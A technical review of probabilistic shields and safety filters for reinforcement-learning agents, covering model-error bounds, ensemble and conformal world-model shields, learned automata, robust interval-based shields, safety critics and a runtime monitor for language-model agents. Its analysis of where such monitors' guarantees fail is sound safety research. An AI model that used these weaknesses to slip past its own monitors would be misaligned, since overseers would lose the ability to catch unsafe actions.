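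Small errors at each step can add up to a large error in μ. The table gives the worst case, 1 − (1 − one-step error)ⁿ.

| One-step error | Largest error in μ, 15 steps | Largest error in μ, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.003 | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| 0.01 | 14.0% | 26.0% |
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 78.5% |

In the worst case, every model error leads to a missed safety violation. Most errors in a real model will be less harmful, and many will be unrelated to safety. Goodall and Belardinelli call their condition "quite strong" and suggest it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

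### How much data the condition takes

In an environment with finitely many states, an agent can estimate transition probabilities by counting. If it has taken an action 1,000 times in a state and reached the edge 300 times, its estimate is 0.3. The third theorem gives the number of visits m after which the one-step error in a given state is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ (|S|² / α²) · ln(2|S||A| / δ),

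where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The agent has to try each action this often in that state, except for actions that its policy almost never takes.

With 100 states, four actions, α = 0.003 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹⁰ visits for each state and action. If an action can lead to only four next states, as in many grid worlds, 4 replaces 100 in the formula and the number falls to about 10⁷. One action in one state would then still need as many visits as the steps each agent took in an entire Atari training run. Covering all 100 states at once with the same confidence would take even more.

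The figure of 10¹⁰ is partly due to a loose proof, which requires each of the 100 transition probabilities to be estimated separately, to within 0.00003. A sharper inequality for the whole distribution would reduce it to about 4 million. Even for an action with only two possible outcomes, though, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 170,000 tries for an accuracy of 0.003 with 90 per cent confidence.

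The visits must also include dangerous states, and trying even the best action at the edge 10 million times would lead to about two million falls. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* acknowledges that the error condition may be met only if the agent explores the entire state space sufficiently. A working shield prevents this exploration by keeping the agent away from the edge. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build shields that allow for the remaining uncertainty in the transition probabilities, so they do not require a nearly exact model.

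### Why a low training loss is not enough

A world model that works from images has no table of states in which to count visits. Goodall and Belardinelli's fourth theorem, which is meant to cover this case, assumes that the latent state contains everything that past observations and actions reveal about the real state. The distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next real state is then at most the distance between the corresponding distributions of the next latent state.

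This follows from the data-processing inequality: processing two distributions in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. Here the processing maps latent states to real ones. For the inequality to apply, a given latent state must stand for the same mixture of real situations whether it comes from a real image or is predicted by the model.

DreamerV3's training reduces the divergence between the encoder's and the transition predictor's distributions. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that this lowers an upper bound on the model error, and they hope that their earlier theorems then apply. But they do not measure whether the error is below 0.003 in every state, and a low training loss would not show that it is.

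The theorem requires the model's error to be limited in each state, but the loss only measures the average error over stored experience. If an agent has visited a dangerous state ten times and its memory holds a million steps, the size used in the Atari experiments, then being completely wrong about what follows from that state adds only 0.00001 to the average one-step error. The stored experience also comes from earlier versions of the policy, and an improved policy may reach states that none of them visited.

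The size of the loss does not show the size of the error either. In a random environment, even a perfect model has a positive loss, because each new image gives the encoder information that the transition predictor could not have had. DreamerV3 also uses a technique called free bits, which stops penalising the divergence between the encoder and the predictor once it falls below a set level, so training does not push it to zero.

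Finally, the loss compares the outputs of the transition predictor and the encoder, which are parts of the same model. If the encoder does not distinguish ice from dry road, the predictor can match its output perfectly without predicting any skids. The latent state then lacks information that the images contained, which violates the theorem's assumption.

### What the critics' average hides

The theorems assume that the shield correctly identifies whether an imagined future is safe. Without safety critics, it does so if the predicted costs are correct. Each violation has cost C, so a total below γ^(H−1) · C, where H is the number of imagined steps, means that none of these steps was a violation. With critics, the shield can classify a future as safe even though a violation is likely, because the critics' value for its last state is an average. Goodall and Belardinelli do not analyse how this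 averaging affects their guarantee, and the calculations that follow are not from their papers.

If every imagined future ends in a state with a 60 per cent chance of an imminent violation, all 512 stay below the cost limit of 0.917 · C, so the shield estimates the risk as zero. If it had imagined all 30 steps, about 307 of the futures would have contained a violation. The first version of the method, where γ was 0.999, had a limit of 0.971 · C and would also estimate the risk as zero.

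If a violation occurs within the remaining 15 steps, it adds at least 0.959 · C to the critics' value. A value below 0.917 · C therefore shows only that the probability of such a violation is less than about 96 per cent. With an accurate model and accurate critics, the check is sound if such a violation is either certain or impossible.

One way to repair the check is to average the total costs of all the futures instead of marking each one as safe or unsafe. Any violation within 30 steps adds at least 0.917 · C to a future's total cost, so if the average is at most a tenth of that, the risk of such a violation is at most 10 per cent. This holds if the model and critics are accurate, the sample is large enough, and the shield discounts the critics' value for the steps already imagined. In the example, the average would be far above the limit, so the shield would reject the action. But the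 repaired check is very cautious, because the critics also count violations beyond the horizon. With γ = 0.997, it would reject an action that is certain to lead to a violation even if that violation is almost 800 steps away.

Critics are also subject to model error, because they learn from futures generated by the world model. Goodall and Belardinelli use critics to look further ahead "without running into accumulating errors", but if the model leaves out a 0.3 per cent chance of a violation at every step, the critics learn a value of 0 when the correct value is about half of C.

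### Ensembles that measure disagreement

Because a designer usually cannot prove that the model error is small, some researchers try to detect unreliable predictions while the robot runs. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* presents UNISafe, which uses an ensemble of networks that each predict the next latent state from the current latent state and action. The networks are trained on the same data but start from different random parameters. Their predictions tend to be similar where the data contains many examples and to differ where it contains few.

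A measure of disagreement must exclude ordinary randomness. If a coin toss decides what happens next, every network should predict even odds, however much data it has. UNISafe therefore measures the uncertainty of the combined prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of each network's prediction. The difference is zero when all the networks make the same prediction, even if that prediction is uncertain.

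UNISafe scores the whole transition because the predicted latent state alone can look normal. When the world model predicted that the robot would jump from a failure region to a safe place, that place was familiar and only the jump was unusual.

The researchers set the limit on disagreement using conformal prediction, a method that calibrates a threshold on data held back from training. They record the disagreement along each held-back trajectory and choose a limit that familiar transitions stay below with at least a stated probability. They calibrate on whole trajectories because successive steps depend on one another. The guarantee covers only familiar transitions. Unfamiliar ones may also stay below the limit, and the researchers had no labelled examples of those to calibrate on.

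UNISafe treats every transition above the limit as a failure. Its backup policy learns to avoid both these transitions and the known failures, so the robot can turn away before it reaches a state where the predictions become unreliable. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a real robot arm, on three camera-based tasks that included a game of Jenga with a human operator. They report that it prevented failures even though the world model's training data only partly covered the hazards.

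Such a shield would block an agent that is still learning from the experience its model most needs. This problem does not arise in UNISafe's tests because its world model learns from a fixed data set collected beforehand.

### Checking predictions against what happens

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate this with a simulated car. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery area in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low everywhere, including in the slippery area, where the predictions were wrong.

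One shielding method measures the world model's prediction error at each step. The model predicts the next latent state, the encoder then infers the latent state from the new image, and the distance between the two is the error. The shield uses past errors to set a radius around its next prediction and searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value. If this value is too low, the shield hands control to a backup policy. Larger errors widen the radius, so the shield intervenes more often when the model has been less accurate.

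A technique called adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius. The designer chooses a target α for the share of errors that may fall outside it. The shield keeps a working value αₜ and sets the radius so that about a share αₜ of the past errors would exceed it. After each step, it updates this value:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the latest error fell outside the radius and 0 if not, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, for example, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.005. The two balance when one step in ten is a miss.

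Cao and Bansal also set an upper limit on the radius, because a very wide search would include latent states that don't correspond to anything real. They calibrate this limit on recorded trajectories, and the shield uses the limit as its radius until it has observed some errors.

They prove that, with high probability, the share of misses over T steps is at most α, plus a small allowance from the calibration, plus (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ). With the example settings, the last term is 0.019 for 1,000 steps and 0.19 for 100, so the guarantee is weak for short episodes. The proof also assumes that new trajectories statistically resemble the calibration trajectories. Driving through a slippery area breaks this assumption if the calibration data contain no such areas.

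Even where the guarantee holds, it limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot violates the safety requirement. The safety values are learned in the same world model, so they can be wrong even for a latent state inside the radius. The robot can also crash on a single step where the error exceeds the radius.

In the slippery-car test, the car collided with an obstacle under the earlier latent-space shields, including UNISafe. With the new method, the prediction error rose when the car entered the slippery area, and the shield steered it away in time. Cao and Bansal also report that in further simulation and hardware tests, the robots had significantly fewer failures than with earlier methods and still completed their tasks.

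The first sign of trouble appeared when the car was still several steps from the obstacle. A model that omits the fall at the edge gives no such warning, because its predictions can be accurate at every step until the agent falls.

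## Can an explicit model be learned with known error?

An explicit model lists its states and gives a probability for every transition, so its errors are easier to measure than those of a neural world model. If an action led to the edge in 30 of 100 attempts, we can calculate statistically how far the true probability is likely to be from 0.3. In her 2026 lecture, Könighofer points to recent progress in learning such discrete models. A learner has to find the model's structure (which states and transitions exist) and the probability of each transition. Some methods learn both, while others take the structure as given and learn only the probabilities.

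### Merging recorded runs into states

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start with no model and learn one while the agent trains. Their method, dynamic shielding, records every run, builds an automaton from the records, and solves a safety game on it to compute a classical shield. It regularly rebuilds the automaton and the shield as more runs come in.

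A variant of RPNI, a standard algorithm for learning automata from examples, builds the automaton. It first arranges all recorded runs in a tree, where runs share a branch for as long as they are identical, so each point stands for one exact history. The algorithm then merges points whose recorded futures do not contradict each other, and the merged points become the states of the automaton.

Merging lets the shield predict dangers the agent has not yet met. Suppose an agent walks along the top of a cliff, and the records contain only its moves and whether it fell. It fell after "up, right, down" and also after "up, right, right, down". If the algorithm merges the points reached by "up, right" and "up, right, right", the model predicts that "down" is fatal after any number of steps to the right. The shield therefore blocks "down" along the whole cliff after only two falls.

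The same merge can do harm, for example when the goal lies at the far end of the cliff and the agent has to step down to reach it. The shield then blocks that step too, and the agent never collects the record that would correct the model. The original RPNI algorithm merges two points whenever no record contradicts the merge, so such mistakes are common when there are few records. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if a sufficiently long sequence of moves and outcomes appears in the records after both. They require longer sequences while the agent's episodes are short, so the condition for merging usually loosens as training goes on.

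They also treat every action the agent has not yet tried as safe. A classical shield would block these actions, because the model contains no transition that keeps the agent safe afterwards, and the agent could never explore. With this change, the shield blocks an action only if the records, or a generalisation from them, show that it can lead to a violation. The agent must therefore experience each kind of danger at least once.

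### What dynamic shielding guarantees and achieves

Waga and colleagues prove that their shield is safe if the learned automaton correctly covers everything the real system can do. RPNI learns such an automaton once the records include a "characteristic set" of runs. The shield may prevent some of these runs, but if the agent eventually tries every permitted action, and its episodes are long enough to reach every state, the shield ends up blocking all unsafe actions. The theorem gives no limit on how many episodes this takes, so the designer cannot measure how wrong the model might be at any given time.

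The method also assumes that the agent's action and the environment's response determine the next state. Randomness is allowed only if the shield can observe its outcome. In the hot-water tank, for example, the shield observes how much water flowed in and out. To meet this assumption, the researchers removed all other randomness from their test environments.

Dynamic shielding was tested in seven environments, including the tank, a taxi task, a simulated self-driving car and a racing game, with 30 training runs for each. The comparison agents had either no shield or "safe padding", an earlier method that learns a model without merging states. Dynamic shielding led to the fewest training episodes with unwanted behaviour in all seven environments. In the racing game, it reduced them by about 77 per cent compared with no shield. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, they fell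 by only 20 per cent, from 6,996 to 5,623.

The trained agents were usually better as well. In the taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57 to 100 per cent. But in the grid world it fell from 80 to 73 per cent, and in a task where a robot must stay on the pavement, the average reward fell from 0.93 to 0.67. Waga and colleagues think the shield blocked useful exploration there by generalising too far. Computing the shields lengthened a training run by up to two and a half hours.

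### Learning structure and probabilities together

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to environments with hidden chance events, such as a floor on which the agent sometimes slips. It uses IOAlergia, which also builds a tree of recorded runs but counts how often each branch occurred. The algorithm merges two points in the tree if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what follows them. Dividing the counts by their totals gives the transition probabilities of the resulting MDP.

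After every 1,000 training episodes, the algorithm learns an MDP from all the records so far, and a new shield based on this MDP guards the next 1,000 episodes. The shield looks two steps ahead and uses the relative rule of Jansen and colleagues. In the model used during training, an untried action leaves the agent where it is. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming instead that every untried action causes a violation.

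Someone still has to decide what the records contain. In the experiments, a hand-written function reduces each position to its terrain type and the directions of any pits on neighbouring tiles. Because the function supplies the locations of nearby pits, the algorithm mainly has to learn how the agent slips on each terrain.

The researchers tested the method in 24 slippery grid worlds, which came in three layouts and eight sizes, and repeated each test 30 times:

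- In the "zigzag" layout, where the direct route runs past pits over slippery tiles, the shield made no difference in the three smallest grids. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes.
- In the "walls" layout, the shield again helped only from the fourth size up. In the largest grid, all shielded agents reached the goal reliably after about 18,000 episodes.
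- In the "slippery shortcuts" layout, the shield made hardly any difference at any size, probably because the pits are further from the best routes.

Tappler and colleagues found that the shield helped in the walls layout whenever the learned model had fewer states than the grid had tiles. In the smallest grids, the model had more states than there were tiles. Many tiles look the same to the algorithm, so it can distinguish them only by what happened before, which requires additional states.

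The learned MDP approaches the true one as the number of records grows without limit, but the researchers state that there are no guarantees for a finite amount of data. Each probability is a point estimate with no measure of its error.

### Models of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to learn similar models of agents controlled by large language models. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment of a run by a list of yes-or-no facts chosen by experts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It estimates the probability of each transition by counting how often one combination of facts follows another. In one example, a household agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 16.85 per cent. The experts also rule out impossible transitions,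 and the method gives every remaining transition a small probability even if it never occurred in the records.

A monitor uses these counts to calculate how likely the agent is to stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if the probability is too low. In tests with household agents, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent still completed 80 per cent as many tasks as without the monitor. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but fewer tasks were completed than when it was asked to reconsider. In driving scenarios, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance at a setting that produced no false alarms.

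The model is a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no actions. It predicts what will happen if the agent carries on as usual, so the monitor cannot compare one action with another as a shield does. The probabilities describe the agent and its environment together, so the old counts may no longer apply if a developer changes the agent's instructions or the underlying language model, whereas an MDP of the kitchen would remain valid. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions AgentGuard, a system that learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs.

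Wang and colleagues also analyse how much data their estimates need. With 184 observations, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of turning on the stove would run from about 0.12 to 0.23. Some researchers build shields from such intervals, which makes this uncertainty part of the model.

### From counts to intervals

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating a probability from a count. Suppose an action led to the edge k times in n attempts. The upper limit is the probability at which a result of k or fewer would occur only τ/2 of the time, and the lower limit is the probability at which a result of k or more would be equally rare. Statisticians calculate them from the beta distribution:

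lower limit = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k)

If k is 0, the lower limit is 0, and if k equals n, the upper limit is 1. Whatever the true probability is, the interval contains it with probability at least 1 − τ.

In the edge example, the true risk of action a is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the threshold is 0.05. Suppose that a led to the edge 10 times in 100 attempts, and that the best action at the edge ended in a fall 20 times in 100. With τ = 0.05, the upper limits are 0.176 and 0.292. The risk could therefore be as high as 0.176 × 0.292 = 0.051, just above the threshold, so a cautious shield blocks a. If the same rates come from 1,000 attempts each, the upper limits fall to 0.120 and 0.226, the highest plausible risk is 0.027, and the shield allows a.

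A point estimate would have correctly allowed a after 100 attempts, but with less data it is often wrong. Suppose the fall probability of 0.2 is known and the agent has tried c ten times. The shield allows c if the estimated chance of reaching the edge is at most 0.25, which means c led there no more than twice. The true chance is 0.3, so the risk of c is 0.06, above the limit of 0.05, yet the shield would allow c about 38 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts, it would still wrongly allow c about 16 per cent of the time.

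After ten attempts, a shield based on Clopper–Pearson intervals would never make this mistake, because it would not allow any action. Even for an action that had never led to the edge, the upper limit would be 0.31 and the highest plausible risk 0.062. After 100 attempts, the shield would wrongly allow c in about one in a thousand cases.

The confidence applies to each interval separately. Two intervals at 95 per cent are both correct with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and for ψ transitions the overall confidence is at least 1 − ψτ. A designer who wants 95 per cent confidence in the whole model must therefore set τ to 0.05/ψ. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues include a gridworld with 225 cells and five actions among their test environments. If any cell could follow any other, ψ is 225² × 5, or about 250,000. Each interval is then roughly 2.7 times as wide as one at 95 per cent, and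 narrowing it to the same width takes about seven times as many samples.

### A game against the worst case

The intervals turn the MDP into a robust MDP, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in given sets. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat it as a game. The agent chooses an action, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the worst probabilities that the intervals permit and that add up to 1. The lowest violation probability that the agent can guarantee from a state s satisfies

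β(s) = min over actions a of max over permitted P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′),

with β(s) = 1 for a violation. The formula resembles the recursion for a probabilistic shield with known probabilities, but it includes the opponent's choice and has no look-ahead horizon. β therefore covers violations at any time in the future.

A classical shield also assumes an opponent, but one that can force any possible transition. Here, the opponent can only raise a slip probability from, say, 0.10 to 0.12, so the shield can still distinguish small risks from large ones.

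A threshold that applies to each state separately does not limit the risk of the whole run. In the first section's example, an agent faces four decisions, each with a harmless action A and an action B that leads to disaster with probability 0.1. A simple shield with a limit of 0.1 allows B every time. The robust shield prevents this with a violation budget, which records how much risk the agent may still take. The budget starts at the permitted probability p. With each action, the agent chooses how much budget it will have in each possible next state. That amount must be at least β for the state, and the average across next states, under the worst-case probabilities, must not exceed the current budget.

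An agent that chooses B must reserve a budget of 1 for the disaster. This uses its whole budget of 0.1, since 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so if it survives, it has nothing left and must choose A from then on. An agent that chooses A keeps its budget for later.

The budget also lets the agent choose at random between actions. Suppose that the agent has tried c 1,000 times and reached the edge 300 times. The upper limit is then 0.330, and the highest plausible risk of c is 0.330 × 0.226, or about 0.075, compared with 0.027 for a. If the whole run may have a risk of 0.05, the agent can choose c up to about 48 per cent of the time and a otherwise, which keeps the average risk below 0.05. If it knew the exact probabilities, without the remaining uncertainty, it could choose c 75 per cent of the time.

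### Soundness and near-optimality

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it permits meets the safety requirement whatever the opponent does. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the guarantee also holds in the real environment, both during and after training. The agent also always has a permitted way to continue. Because the intervals are correct with only 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee that the probability of a violation is at most p holds with that same confidence.

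A shield that blocked almost everything could also be sound, so the paper also proves that the shield is near-optimal, meaning that for every safe policy in the real environment, it permits one that earns almost as much reward. The possible loss comes from the inexact calculation of β, the width of the intervals, and the agent's switch to a cautious policy after T steps in the proof.

The bound on this loss is useful mainly for describing the long run. For example, suppose future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step and the safest policy's risk is 0.1 below the permitted level. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible difference in reward under this bound, the estimated probability distributions would need to be within about 0.00002 of the true ones. Estimating them that accurately by sampling would take billions of attempts at each action. The loss in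 the experiments was much smaller than the bound suggests.

### Samples from every state

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect their data in a simulator, so their experiments do not show an agent learning a model safely. They try every action in every state, including the most dangerous, between 10 and 20,000 times. At 20,000 attempts each, the gridworld with 225 cells and five actions takes 22.5 million simulated moves. On a real robot, the attempts in dangerous states would cause many accidents.

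The simulator only has to reproduce the safety-relevant abstraction, and the agent does not need it once the shield is finished. But the intervals describe the simulator's probabilities, so if the simulated floor is less slippery than the real one, more samples narrow the intervals around the wrong value. Records from the real environment would avoid this problem, but an action that nobody has tried there has an interval from 0 to 1 for every possible outcome, so the shield has to use worst-case probabilities for it.

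The method also needs outside information about which transitions are possible. If an action has never led to the edge in 1,000 attempts, the upper limit on the probability that it will is still 0.0037, and data alone cannot lower that limit to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider two remedies. The designer can supply either the transition graph, which lists the possible transitions without their probabilities, or a known minimum probability for every possible transition. If this minimum is 0.01 and the observed outcomes together have a probability above 0.99, no other outcome is possible. For an action that always had the same outcome, establishing this takes about 370 attempts at 95 per cent confidence. If the real environment contains a fault with a probability of 0.001, the assumed minimum is wrong, and the shield may treat the fault as impossible.

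### Results against point estimates

The tests covered two versions each of the media streaming, gridworld and Pac-Man tasks. In the streaming task, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty but may use a fast connection only a limited number of times. One version of the gridworld allows the agent to touch a bomb if it then reaches a medical station within ten steps and stays there for another step. The Pac-Man shield ignores the coins, which reduces the task to 4,624 states.

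The robust shields met the safety requirement where point estimates often failed, but with little data their agents were much safer than required and gave up more reward than necessary. The reward rose as the intervals narrowed, and with enough data it came close to that of an agent whose shield had the true probabilities. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, no robust shield could be computed from the smallest data sets, because no policy met the requirement under the worst-case probabilities.

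With only 15 test episodes per run and three runs per setting, the tests can reveal a badly unsafe shield but not a slightly unsafe one. In ordinary Pac-Man, the agent must be safe in 95 per cent of episodes, but an agent that is safe in only 90 per cent would still complete 15 episodes without a violation about one time in five. The proof is therefore stronger support for the robust shields than these measurements are.

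### Estimating probabilities while acting

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers the case where no simulator can be set to an arbitrary state. The designer supplies the transition graph, and the agent collects data for estimating the transition probabilities as it learns its task. By default, the method estimates the model and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield looks 100 steps ahead and allows an action if its risk is at most 0.05. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows those whose risk is within 0.01 of the safest action's risk.

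Before the first episode there is no data, so every action looks equally bad under the worst-case probabilities. The shield then falls back on its second rule and allows practically all of them, so the agent is hardly protected.

The paper compares three ways of estimating the probabilities:

- The MAP estimator gives a point estimate. It adds imaginary observations of every possible outcome, so that a few real ones do not produce extreme values.
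- The PAC estimator puts an interval around the estimate using Hoeffding's inequality. These intervals contain all the true probabilities with a stated confidence.
- The LUI estimator, short for "linearly updating intervals", starts with a wide interval and narrows it as data comes in. It is the default, but it has no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

The choice matters in the edge example. The table shows four calculations for the same rates, 10 per cent for reaching the edge with a and 20 per cent for falling there. The LUI calculation uses a starting interval of almost 0 to 1 and the paper's default settings for how quickly the interval narrows.

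| Calculation | Highest plausible risk of a, 100 attempts each | 1,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate from the raw counts | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| LUI | 0.0496 | 0.023 |
| Clopper–Pearson, 95% per interval | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| Hoeffding, 95% per interval | 0.079 | 0.035 |

After 100 attempts, the shield barely allows action a with LUI intervals and still blocks it with the other two kinds. LUI makes the shield useful sooner because its intervals are narrower than the data supports. They shrink in proportion to the number of attempts, but random error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number. After 1,000 attempts, the LUI interval for the probability of reaching the edge runs from 0.099 to 0.109, a quarter of the width of the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the true probability is 0.1, such an interval would miss it more than half the time.

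### Exploring outside the shield

A shield that starts with wide intervals can prevent the agent from ever narrowing them, because it blocks actions about which little is known and the agent therefore never tries them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by having the agent pick a random action from the full set, including those the shield forbids, in 5 per cent of training steps. With these random steps restricted to permitted actions, agents in two of the five test environments missed better routes.

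Random steps remove any firm guarantee during training. An episode of 100 steps contains five on average, and one of them may take the agent over the edge. Even with the PAC estimator, the stated confidence applies to the model, not to the agent's behaviour. The shield also has no violation budget, so an agent can take a permitted risk repeatedly.

Another way to encourage exploration is to use an optimistic shield, which assumes the most favourable probabilities in each interval instead of the worst. If the risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. By trying the action, the agent learns whether the risk is above the limit, but if it is, the agent may have an accident.

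### Results of adaptive shielding

The five test environments had between 202 and 2,000 states, and the researchers repeated each setting 100 times. In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents with a shield computed from the true probabilities. Agents without a shield were generally less safe, especially in two environments where dangerous routes earned high rewards.

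The table shows how the final policies performed for different intervals between updates. Each entry gives the average reward and the probability that an episode is unsafe, which the researchers calculated exactly from the true model.

| Shield recomputed every | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 episodes | 14.94; 12.9% | −10.74; 9.7% | 78.71; 5.4% | 5.12; 0% | −2.32; 0% |
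| 1,000 episodes (default) | 14.89; 8.3% | 5.27; 4.5% | 57.05; 3.6% | 5.12; 0% | 8.27; 3.9% |
| 2,000 episodes | 14.72; 7.0% | 6.06; 4.0% | 57.93; 3.6% | 5.12; 0% | 12.92; 8.2% |

More frequent updates do not reliably help. They made the policy less safe in the aircraft task, where the agent has to keep its distance from another plane. In the gravity task, where the agent has to stay clear of a gravity well, they made the policy safer but far less successful. Each update also changes which actions are available, and in three of the environments the reward dropped temporarily afterwards.

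With the default settings, the aircraft policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, although the shield's threshold is 5 per cent. The shield mostly used its fallback rule, because the other plane moves at random and the agent needs a lot of data to predict it. A cautious attitude gave worse results. The agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. Other routes then looked riskier only because the agent had rarely tried them, so the shield kept the agent on the first one.

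The look-ahead horizon mattered as much as the estimates. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. With horizons of up to 75 steps, it took the more rewarding road and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road. In the gravity task, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but the reward also fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

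### Continuous systems

Counting works only if the agent returns to the same state many times, which a robot arm whose joints can take any angle practically never does. For such systems, researchers often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a continuous quantity from past measurements. For each state and action, it gives a most likely outcome and a standard deviation, which is small near earlier measurements and grows with distance from them. A shield can then require that every plausible outcome is safe, as a robust shield does for a whole interval of probabilities.

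*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, discussed earlier for its backup policy, models the dynamics with Gaussian processes. These need far less data than counting because each measurement also provides information about nearby states. The uncertainty still accumulates over time. For 95 per cent confidence in 30 consecutive predictions together, a shield needs a range about 1.6 times as wide at each step as for a single prediction.

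The model's stated uncertainty is only as reliable as its prior, which is the designer's assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves. If a floor is dry at every measured point, the model will confidently predict that it is dry in between, but a small patch of ice there would violate the smoothness assumption. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make this objection to one earlier method, whose guarantees depend on both the prior and a Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that must keep falling as the system approaches a stable condition, and designers often find it hard to construct one.

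## Can a learned estimate of danger replace look-ahead?

Approximate model-based shielding uses a safety critic only to evaluate the last state of each imagined future. A critic that takes both a state and a proposed action as input can also evaluate the action directly. The shield then needs only a single neural network at run time, with no model of the environment. Three papers from late 2020 developed this idea for reinforcement learning, and roboticists have since combined it with world models.

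### From a risk equation to a filter

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic to estimate the discounted probability of a later violation. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where I(s) is 1 if s is a violation and 0 if not, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The factor 1 − I(s) ends the count at the first violation. The agent does not need the transition probabilities to learn Q. After each step, it compares its estimate for the old state and action with the right-hand side for the state and action that followed, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

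If γ were 1, Q would be the probability that the agent ever violates the requirement. With a smaller γ, a violation that is sure to happen in k steps counts only as γᵏ. The critic therefore has no fixed horizon, but its estimates give less weight to more distant violations. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, even a violation that is sure to happen in 22 steps would fall below the threshold.

The agent samples several actions from its task policy, discards those for which the critic's estimate Q exceeds the threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. If none is left, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk, so the method has no separate backup policy.

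The estimates depend on which policy supplies a′. In the edge example, action a has a risk of 0.09 under the careless task policy, but only 0.02 if the filter also acts at the edge. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs of the filtered policy.

This choice can also stop small risks from adding up. In the earlier example of four decisions between a harmless action A and an action B with a risk of 0.1, suppose the agent prefers B and the limit is 0.1. An exact, undiscounted critic allows B at the last decision. At the third, B would bring the total risk to 0.19 because the agent will also choose B at the last, so the filter blocks it. The filter blocks B at the first two decisions for the same reason, which keeps the risk of the whole run at 0.1. But if the critic learned from a policy that always chose A afterwards, it rates B at 0.1 every time. A new task policy could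 then choose B four times and far exceed the limit.

### Practising in a safer task

Srinivasan and colleagues collect the critic's data in a practice task where failures do little harm. In this task, the agent deliberately tries actions just below the risk threshold to make the critic's estimates more accurate near it. The agent then learns a harder task, using the critic to filter out risky actions. All the tests were in simulation. In one, a four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second before it learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning the faster gait, and about three times as often without the critic. In another, where a robot hand turns a cube, the filtered agent dropped the cube least often but performed worse than the unfiltered one.

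The researchers prove that the filter keeps the discounted risk within the threshold, but only under assumptions they make for the proof. The critic must be exact, and its practice data must cover every state and action that occurs in the new task. Every safe state must offer a safe action, and any transition that can lead to a failure must do so with a probability above ε. Full coverage is hard when the new task takes the agent to states missing from the practice data. The published procedure also leaves the critic unchanged during the new task, so the critic's estimates can become outdated as the policy changes.

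### A separate policy for recovery

Choosing the least risky of several sampled actions helps little if the task policy proposes only dangerous ones. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the same risk equation but trains a backup policy, called the recovery policy, to minimise the critic's risk estimate. The recovery policy acts whenever the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds the threshold. The task policy learns only from reward.

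Before the agent starts, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers produced these violations by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle from various starting points. In another task, a simulated robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours. The researchers supplied 20,000 recorded steps for this task, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

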